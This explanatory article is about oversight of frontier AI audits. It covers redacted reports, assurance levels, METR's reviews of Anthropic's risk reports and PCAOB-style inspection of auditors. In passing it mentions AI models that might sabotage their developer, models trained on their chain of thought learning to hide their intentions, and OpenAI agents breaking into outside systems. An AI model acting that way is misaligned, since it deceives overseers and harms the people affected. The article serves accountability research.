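# Oversight bodies' access to unredacted audit reports in frontier AI auditing

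## What is a frontier AI audit, and who checks the auditor?

In a frontier AI audit, an outside organisation examines how a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models manages safety and security. An audit involves four parties. The developer trains the models and knows far more about them than anyone else. The auditor, a private organisation independent of the developer, examines the developer's models, records and practices and writes a report. An oversight body (an agency, a board or an official) supervises auditors, receives their reports, or both. The public is everyone affected by the result: users, businesses that build on the models, insurers, and people who never use an AI system but could be hurt by one.

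The developer usually pays the auditor directly and shows it some of what the developer knows. The auditor then puts some of what it saw into the report. Before sending a copy to the oversight body, the developer may remove passages, usually to protect trade secrets or security. The oversight body can therefore easily end up with a report that gives the auditor's conclusions but contains very little evidence of whether the auditor did the work. The public often gets only the same redacted copy or a summary.

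### What makes an examination an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some stake in the field's growth. Under their definition, an auditor verifies a developer's specific claims, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

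That last condition rules out most of today's outside testing, since most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues said that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They counted a few recent engagements as early, limited examples, including the evaluation group METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

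They use "frontier" to mean within about a year of the best general performance available. Legislators tend to prefer criteria that are easier to measure, such as training compute combined with revenue.

The proposed audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It also covers the whole company, because an auditor can be right about the public product and still wrong about the developer. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer runs an internal model with broader permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the developer might store its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so carelessly that a thief could copy them and run the model with no safeguards at all.

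### Assurance levels: how much did the auditor see?

Because audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve and depends heavily on what the auditor could examine and for how long.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, and company statements that it mostly takes on trust | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
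| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, compromised monitoring or hardware |
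| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might add that it reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

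An assessor can have deep access but a narrow scope. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is well beyond AAL-1 access. But each assessor covers only its own area (METR, for example, is examining alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run), and the four evaluations together may not amount to an audit of the company.

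The oversight body first has a role at AAL-3, where it "receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself". Lower levels are covered only by a general recommendation that regulators should get the full report "in some cases". It's not clear why access to unredacted reports should wait until AAL-3. The obstacles to reaching that level are mostly technical, like knowing that the developer has disclosed every training run, and none of them prevents an official from reading a complete AAL-1 report. Officials also have reason to read reports at lower levels, because a level describes what the auditor was able to examine, and an auditor with excellent access can still do lazy work.

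### Compliance and adequacy

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a corporate policy setting out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, separate two questions that an outsider could ask about such a document. Does the company follow it? And is it good enough? (They call a voluntary check a "review" and keep "audit" for more formal checks, typically of legal obligations.)

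A framework might require the developer to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a named executive to then decide whether to release it. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the tests took place and whether the executive made the decision, so a developer with weak tests can pass every year. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor asks whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model and whether the executive's threshold for "dangerous" was sensible.

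Adequacy is harder to audit than compliance because somebody has to supply the standard. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulation contains few substantive standards and mostly just requires companies to have some kind of policy. Developers therefore write much of the standard themselves, and their frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk. Outsiders can also bring their own criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scored the frameworks against a detailed list. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess both compliance and adequacy. Legislators have so far leaned towards compliance, which limits what any level of access can achieve, because an official who reads every word of a compliance audit may still not know whether the safeguards would work.

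### What the report contains

Proposals and statutes largely agree on the contents of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues ask for the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The scope section should also list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the developer refused. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, adds an assessment of the developer's internal controls, the audit's methodology, the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which requiring a signature improved results.

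An audit's exclusions deserve as much attention as its conclusions. If a developer withholds its incident records and the auditor reports no problems with incident handling, the developer has benefited from withholding them. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a remedy from financial auditing, where an auditor draws an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly recommends that assessors be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that a company can't pass by staying silent.

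All of this is still the auditor's own account of its work. The auditor's working papers contain the underlying material (test logs, interview notes, and records of what the auditor asked for and when), and an audit report normally includes only a selection of it.

### Why the auditor needs checking

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a different one next year, so the auditor may fear that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Brundage and colleagues support rules against tying the auditor's fee to its findings, but such rules don't remove this pressure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

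Independence is also harder to maintain in frontier AI auditing because there are very few clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay under such a limit.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to its next model. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan relays what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from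 a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Pooled payment would weaken the fee incentive, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access if developers decided whom to let in. It also wouldn't address political or ideological bias, which is harder to spot than a financial interest.

The risk of losing credibility and business is a weak check on lenient auditors, because outsiders mostly can't tell good audits from bad ones. The evidence is confidential, and few people outside the industry have the expertise to read it. Outsiders also have no settled benchmark to compare an audit against. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. An auditor could reach the AAL-1 conclusion about cyberattacks after three weeks of trying every trick it knew to draw out the model's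 abilities, or after running an off-the-shelf test on the first morning, and the more lenient auditor may well be more attractive to hire.

Events also can't be relied on to expose a lenient auditor. A company with false accounts tends to run out of cash eventually, and investigators then look at who signed the accounts. But the worst harms that frontier AI audits address are rare, so a developer with poor safeguards may go years without a catastrophe, and each year without one seems to confirm the auditor's favourable opinion. Smaller failures do come to light, and there were many in 2026, including break-ins by OpenAI's agents into outside systems. But an incident mainly reveals something about the developer. To judge whether the auditor should have seen it coming, somebody has to know what the auditor tested, saw and chose not to pursue.

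Governments could avoid the problem by doing the audits themselves, and public institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they see a benefit in not concentrating power over AI in one institution. They would have private organisations do the audits while public authorities set minimum requirements for auditors and penalise negligent or misleading work. This arrangement only works if the public authority can recognise negligent work, which depends on what it can see.

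### Three levels of access

An oversight body's view of an audit can stop at three points:

1. The redacted report. The oversight body reads what the developer has left in. In the cyberattack example, it would probably learn the conclusion and the general scope, but perhaps not which tests the auditor ran or which weaknesses it found.
2. The full report. The oversight body reads everything the auditor signed, including the sensitive passages. It can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as the auditor describes it. It still has to trust the description.
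3. The full report with working papers and re-performance. The oversight body can also read the test logs and interview notes, see how hard the auditor tried, and have somebody repeat part of the work to find out whether the same result follows.

An oversight body that receives the full report can see what the developer redacted, but it still sees only what the auditor chose to include. The full report may be useful for learning about the developer, but it is a fairly weak check on the auditor unless the oversight body also gets the auditor's working papers. Anyone repeating the auditor's tests would also need the same access to the developer's models that the auditor had, so a legal right to the auditor's files wouldn't be enough by itself.

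Frontier AI audits in the United States are still voluntary as of early December 2026. Six companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord's auditors report to a committee of each company's own board (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The first American legal duty, an annual compliance audit in Illinois, starts on January 1, 2028. Neither California nor New York law has an equivalent (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In Europe, developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors.

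## What does a redacted audit report leave out?

The details that developers redact from audit reports include some that would help a competitor or an attacker and some that mainly show how hard the auditor worked. A single sentence often contains both kinds.

### Who removes text, and on what grounds

The developer normally redacts the report, since it knows which details are secret and has the most to lose if they get out. The auditor may also want to withhold some of its own material. Brundage and colleagues think other auditors should be able to reproduce an audit's key steps from the unredacted report, except for techniques unique to the auditor. They also point out that even the questions and answer keys of a biosecurity test may be too sensitive to publish. A developer could also train its next model on published test questions, after which the test would measure very little.

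The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure" for both reasons. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), this means evaluators should state a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold things like weapons-related datasets and details of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

The usual grounds for a cut are:

- trade secrets, such as how much computing power went into a training run
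- cybersecurity, such as a gap in the systems that protect the model weights
- public safety, such as the wording of a request that got past a safeguard
- national security, such as test questions that draw on classified knowledge of weapons
- privacy, such as users' conversations or the names of employees who spoke to the auditor

American state laws contain similar lists. Trade secrecy is probably the hardest ground to keep narrow, because the facts a company most wants to hide from competitors often also bear on risk. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. For example, a competitor would like to know how much compute a company used to train a new model, and so would anyone trying to judge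 how much more capable that model is than the last one.

Developers can also be more or less open about having cut something. A developer can delete a passage and close the gap, so outsiders can't tell that anything is missing. A black bar shows where the text was, a label gives the reason for the cut, and a short neutral description identifies the kind of thing that was removed. From "Redacted for public safety: the wording of nine requests that got past the filter", readers can learn that at least nine requests got past the filter, without attackers getting any wording to copy. But someone who has read the missing passage has to confirm the label and description, because both come from the developer.

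### An invented example

Suppose an auditor tests a filter that should stop a developer's model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The developer, the auditor and all the numbers here are invented. The same finding might appear in three versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Public summary | The auditor tested the developer's safeguards against weapons misuse. They work broadly as the developer describes, with some room for improvement. |
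| Redacted report | The auditor sent the model █████ (public safety) requests for help with █████ (public safety). The filter failed to stop █████ (cybersecurity). The auditor did not test █████ (trade secret). The filter works broadly as the developer describes. The auditor recommends improving it. |
| Full report | Over two days, the auditor sent the model 50 requests for help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The filter failed to stop nine of them (18%). The developer supplied 40 of the requests, and two of those got through. The auditor wrote the other ten, and seven of those got through. The developer refused access to the version of the model that its own staff use, so the auditor did not test it. The filter works broadly as the developer describes. The auditor recommends improving it. |

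Readers of the public summary learn almost nothing about the auditor's work except that a test took place and that the auditor was fairly satisfied. "Some room for improvement" could describe a filter that fails once in a thousand attempts or one that fails most of the time.

The redacted report is slightly more useful because it shows that the filter failed at least once and that the auditor left something untested. But the reader can't tell whether the auditor sent five requests or five thousand. The reader will also probably assume that the last black bar hides one of the developer's secrets, when it mostly hides a refusal that the auditor accepted.

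The full report shows that the 18% figure is misleading, because it combines a 5% failure rate on the developer's requests with a 70% failure rate on the auditor's. Ten requests are too few to estimate the second rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 35% to 93%). But the interval for the developer's requests extends only to about 17%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor's ten requests are probably the better guide to real misuse, since an attacker wouldn't use only requests the developer had already thought of.

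The full report is also the first version that includes anything damaging about the auditor. The auditor let the developer supply 80% of the test, stopped after two days, when most of its own requests were getting through, and then wrote a conclusion that its numbers don't really support. An official who read this could ask the auditor pointed questions, but still couldn't tell whether the auditor had tried another thirty requests and left them out, because that information would be in the working papers.

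### How redaction can protect the auditor

There is a defensible reason for every cut in the example, but each cut also hides a weakness in the audit. A developer could reasonably prefer not to publish the failure rate, because if each attempt independently has an 18% chance of success, an attacker who makes twelve attempts has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.82¹²) of getting through at least once. However, the developer has also cut the sample size, which was small through the auditor's own failing. Removing the description of the requests also hides the fact that the developer wrote most of them, and the refusal of access is cut along with the name of the developer's internal system.

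The developer could have redacted only the pathogen and perhaps the failure rates, and left in the two days, the 50 requests, the fact that it supplied 40 of them, and the refusal. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing who wrote the test requests. So a lot of what redaction hides about auditors doesn't need to be hidden, and a reasonably careful editor could restore it.

Neither the developer nor the auditor has much reason to object to excessive redactions. The developer has paid for a favourable report, and a lenient auditor won't want to reveal that it did only two days' work. In a lawsuit, the opposing party would usually challenge an excessive claim of secrecy, but an audit may have no opposing party. A careful auditor does have a reason to object, because the same redactions hide the 5,000 requests it made and make its report look like everybody else's. However, objecting would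 bring it into conflict with its client.

### Who should get which version?

Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the report for different readers. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and other relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The public would also get a standardised summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. An arbitrator would settle disagreements about what to redact, or a standard-setting body would once one exists.

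How much the government bodies learn depends largely on how "lightly" is interpreted. In the invented example, a light redaction might remove only the pathogen, leaving an official with nearly everything in the full report. But a developer might also consider the redacted version in the table light, since it keeps all the conclusions. A rule that specified what must stay in (sample sizes, refusals, who designed the tests) would be clearer than the word "lightly".

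The auditor's statement guards against a developer that misrepresents a critical audit, but not against a lenient audit. The auditor in the example concluded that the filter works broadly as described, so it could honestly attest that the positive public summary is fair. Arbitration has a similar weakness, because it needs two parties who disagree. A government body could object to a cut, but unless it or the arbitrator can see the missing passage, it would be arguing about text it hasn't read.

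Some changes happen before there is a finished report to redact. Brundage and colleagues would let the company respond to draft findings, correct factual errors and supply missing context. This is fair to the company and probably makes reports more accurate. It also gives the company a chance to persuade the auditor to drop a finding, and a finding dropped from a draft leaves no redaction mark. As a safeguard, Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record.

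### What reviewers found when they read both versions

Most of the public evidence about what redacted reports leave out comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. METR read the unredacted reports and commented on the redactions. These reviews fall short of full audits, but METR was in roughly the position of an oversight body that has the unredacted report.

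For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered four things:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons were right
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
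- whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were small and covered technical details of training and data filtering, differences between generations of models, and the state of internal research. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one where it occurred.

METR pressed Anthropic on one gap. Part of the argument that the models were safe relied on how much more capable they were than earlier ones, and Anthropic had cut the evidence for this. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement to the public version saying it had given METR an estimate of the increase in training scale. Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret, and METR agreed with that. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate.

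In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined five redactions. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and would have added "operational security" to the justification for the fifth. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

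These two reviews suggest that a developer can redact honestly and lightly, but also that much of the important evidence was never in the report. During the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Such pressure matters because a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wasn't able to publish the checklist answers, and readers know about the correction because METR chose to describe it.

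In 2026, METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and withdrew or softened several criticisms after private replies. For example, it had wanted a better explanation of why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than its predecessors. Anthropic told METR something about the cause, METR dropped the objection, and the public learned only that private correspondence had resolved it. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each such piece of information in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, still drew on non-public evidence, even though the section under review contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on.

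METR partly addressed this by keeping a record of its own changes. An appendix to the Opus 4.6 review lists the criticisms that METR removed after Anthropic revised its report, including two that METR had rated significant. Readers can therefore see METR's original objections and judge whether it dropped them too easily.

### When the cuts remove most of the evidence

In November 2026 Anthropic's redactions were much heavier, and this time they applied to METR's own assessment. METR had spent August 12 to October 29 examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR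 acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, an omission thezvi complained about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers know that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months and that it wasn't confident about this, but they can't see what it looked at.

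METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A public report can understate a risk because of what the developer cut or how it wrote the rest, and someone who has only that report can't detect either. The difference was also relevant to a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

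Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. McCandlish conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument against publication but a much weaker one against giving one complete copy to an oversight body, though officials can leak too.

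The contrast with the earlier reviews is probably due largely to the subject. An argument that a model won't sabotage its developer can rest largely on published tests, while evidence about how fast a company's research is moving is nearly all commercially sensitive. If so, redaction will matter most in audits of training and internal use, where outsiders have the fewest other sources. But this evidence comes from a single developer that invited the scrutiny, and a developer that submits to an audit only because a law requires it may well redact more.

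### Control over what the reviewer publishes

A developer that can block a whole review has little need to redact it. Anthropic had a general right to veto the Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic's publication review led METR to reword one minor criticism to reveal less about the model's training, and METR disclosed this. Anthropic still had the veto in October 2026. That month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

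Companies in an earlier METR pilot had more freedom to withhold information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise this information, and METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers of that report therefore couldn't tell how many redactions there were or assess them. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

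In October 2026 Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The heavy redactions in November came under an older arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. It's too early to know whether the narrower categories would have kept much of that evidence in the report, since commercially sensitive training details could well be one of them.

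Other evaluators have weaker rights. CNA reported that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. If it needs approval to publish that review, a favourable one would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic might not have approved an unfavourable one.

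The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, addresses this kind of problem. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Evaluators must disclose who they are, what they examined, what limits the developer placed on their access, what constraints applied to publication, and any potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their payment shouldn't depend on the results, and they should be free to choose their methods.

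A developer could disclose almost all of this without revealing a secret. If the auditor in the invented example had followed AEF-1, the public would have known that the developer had refused some access and could restrict what the auditor published. The auditor would also have had trouble showing that it chose its methods freely, because four-fifths of the test was the developer's own. Even with these terms disclosed, the small sample would remain redacted unless the auditor chose to count it as part of the scope.

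## What does it mean to inspect the audit itself?

The auditor supplied every number in the full report from the invented example. It could have written the same page without sending any requests, and an official reading the page could not tell the difference.

Financial regulators regularly find poor audit work behind finished reports. Canada's regulator of public company auditors, CPAB (2026), inspected 120 audit files in 2025 and had significant findings in 23% of them (about 28 files), down from 34% in 2023. Someone who had read only the 120 audit reports would probably have had little chance of identifying those 28.

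The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, publishes its inspection procedure in some detail. Proposals for AI auditing often use financial auditing as a model. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for mandatory AI audits by professional auditors under government oversight, and Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors". Most of the PCAOB's inspection steps would apply to AI audits, but some would need changes.

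### Choosing what to inspect

Under the PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections*, the board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Inspectors review only some of a firm's audits. The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* puts the number at about 50 to 60 a year for a Big Four firm.

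Inspectors pick most of the audits they review based on risk. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists economic trends, developments in the company's industry, changes in its market value, the audit partner and the firm's inspection history among the factors. Inspectors pick the rest at random, to be less predictable. The firm has no say in either choice. Inspectors then review only certain areas of each audit, usually complex ones or ones where auditors often make mistakes.

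This is a sensible way to find bad audits, but it doesn't reliably measure how common they are. Logothetis acknowledged in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026) that the sample is non-statistical. If inspectors found problems in 30% of the audits they picked, the rate among all audits could well be lower, because they looked for audits likely to have problems.

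Frontier developers are so few that an oversight body could open the file on every annual audit, but it would still have to choose which parts to read. It might read the work on weapons safeguards one year and the work on the security of model weights the next, plus one area chosen at random each year after the auditor has signed. If auditors knew that inspectors always read the chapter on biological weapons, they would have good reason to do that chapter well and rush the rest.

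### Reading the file and questioning the team

For each area they select, inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the work, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The PCAOB's rules require the firm and its staff to cooperate, give inspectors access to any record in their possession, custody or control, let inspectors copy it, and answer questions orally or in writing.

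This right would be of little use if auditors could choose what to write down. The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, therefore requires the file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what it found, and what it concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work and who reviewed it.

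Several of the PCAOB's more specific rules make it harder for an auditor to leave something out:

- The auditor must keep information that contradicts its final conclusion on a significant issue, along with a record of what it did in response.
- A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement.
- The auditor must identify the items it examined. The standard gives the example of a sample that starts at invoice number 452 and takes every 40th invoice after that.
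- The auditor must assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing its report (a deadline the board has phased in by size of firm) and keep it for seven years. After those 14 days it may add to the file, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not delete anything.

If the file doesn't show that the auditor carried out a procedure, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it did. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough by itself, so an auditor can't rely on interviews alone to convince inspectors that it ran a test it didn't record.

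The same standard also requires the lead auditor in a financial audit to obtain and review key records from the other auditors before releasing the report. These include the significant risks they identified, how they responded, and any significant findings that contradict their conclusions. AI auditors may need a similar rule, because a single organisation will often lack the full range of expertise, from biosecurity to network security, and will subcontract part of the work. Without such a rule, the inspector of an AI audit might find only a subcontractor's two-page summary in the file on biological weapons.

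### What an AI audit file would need

To make audits reproducible, Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to record their procedures, evidence and criteria and the reasoning behind key judgements. Translated into the things an AI auditor handles, this might come to the following:

| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and configuration, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools, its sampling settings and the filters in force | Whether the auditor tested what the report describes, and whether customers use the same thing |
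| Every prompt and complete response, including runs that the auditor abandoned | Whether the auditor left out inconvenient results |
| The scoring rules, each score, and who or what assigned it | Whether "failure" meant the same thing throughout |
| Attempts per task, techniques, working hours and computing budget | How hard the auditor tried to draw out the model's abilities |
| Each request for access or documents, with its date, the reply and the reason for any refusal | Whether the auditor asked for the right things and how easily it gave up |
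| Interview notes, including who else was in the room | Whether employees described what they actually do or repeated the official policy |
| Drafts, the developer's comments on them, and the auditor's reason for each change | Whether the developer corrected facts or bargained over conclusions |

The invented example shows how the first two records work together. Suppose the inspector opens the log and finds 80 requests, where the report mentions 50. The auditor wrote all 30 of the extra requests, and 21 of them got through. With these included, the filter failed on 30 of 80 requests, or about 38%, instead of the reported 18%. The failure rate on the auditor's own requests is still 70%, but it is now based on 40 requests instead of ten. The 95% confidence interval therefore shrinks from roughly 35–93% to 53–83%.

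This may be concealment, or the auditor may have run the 30 requests on its first morning against an older version of the filter and properly excluded them when the developer pointed this out. The inspector can tell which happened only if the file records the exact filter version for every run. An auditor that followed the PCAOB's rule on contradictory evidence would also have kept the 30 results and explained why it excluded them.

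The record of effort has no close counterpart in finance. A financial auditor who compares an invoice with a payment usually learns whether they match. When an AI auditor fails to get a model to help with a cyberattack, either the model can't do it or the auditor didn't try hard enough to draw out the ability, which AI researchers call elicitation. The transcript of a weak attempt looks much like the transcript of a safe model. The number of attempts also matters. If none of ten independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). If none of 300 succeeds, the upper limit is about 1%. Both auditors could truthfully report that they found no successful attempt. Both limits apply only to the kind of attempts the auditor made, so they don't cover a cleverer attacker.

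The oversight body also needs access to these records. To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors might work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices that the developer issues. That is reasonable security, but it could leave most of the working papers in the developer's hands. A rule like the PCAOB's, which covers records in the auditor's possession, custody or control, might then give the oversight body few records. Legal limits on what an auditor may write down would reduce them further.

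### Deciding whether the evidence was enough

When an inspector suspects a deficiency, the team first discusses it with the firm and may look at more documents. If the team still suspects a deficiency, it sends the firm a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then considers whether, when the auditor issued its report, it had obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion.

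Whether an audit was done properly is a different question from whether the auditor's opinion was right. An auditor that correctly guesses that a company's accounts are accurate has still done a deficient audit. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. The PCAOB often can't tell whether they are, because its inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company has made public, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

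An AI inspector with the same rights would be in a weaker position, because listed companies publish detailed accounts and AI developers publish much less. The inspector might establish that an auditor had no adequate basis for calling a model safe, but still not know whether the model is safe. That finding is enough to judge the auditor, but the official who receives it would still need someone to go back and test the model.

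Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an AI audit into three stages, which are developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. The auditor in the invented example made mistakes in all three. An inspector can probably check the judgement most easily, because all the evidence is in the file. Checking the design is harder, because the inspector has to imagine tests that the auditor never ran. Stein and colleagues recommend that government AI safety institutes get access to information from both developers and auditors so they can judge audits as well as models. They base this on case studies of nine auditing regimes, but they don't measure how effective each regime was.

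An inspector also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. PCAOB inspectors compare the auditor's work with detailed auditing standards. Frontier AI auditing has no such standards yet, so for now an inspector could mainly check whether the auditor followed its own plan and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. The inspector could also give the same evidence to a second auditor and see whether it reaches a similar conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest such agreement as one measure of audit quality. If two competent auditors read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a filter works, the problem may lie with the criteria rather than with either auditor.

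### Inspecting the firm as well as the file

PCAOB inspectors also examine how the audit firm runs itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, requires them to evaluate the firm's quality control system alongside selected audits. They look at how the firm decides which clients to accept, how it evaluates and pays its partners, and how it checks its own work. Promoting partners for keeping clients happy will probably affect every audit a firm does, including those inspectors don't review.

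Logothetis wants inspections to focus more on these systems, while still reviewing individual files to check how the systems work in practice. His examples include the accounting firm Marcum. Regulators alleged that Marcum's rapid growth had exceeded its capacity and led to failures in supervision and documentation across its audits. AI auditors face a similar danger, because new laws could multiply the demand for audits much faster than anyone can train auditors.

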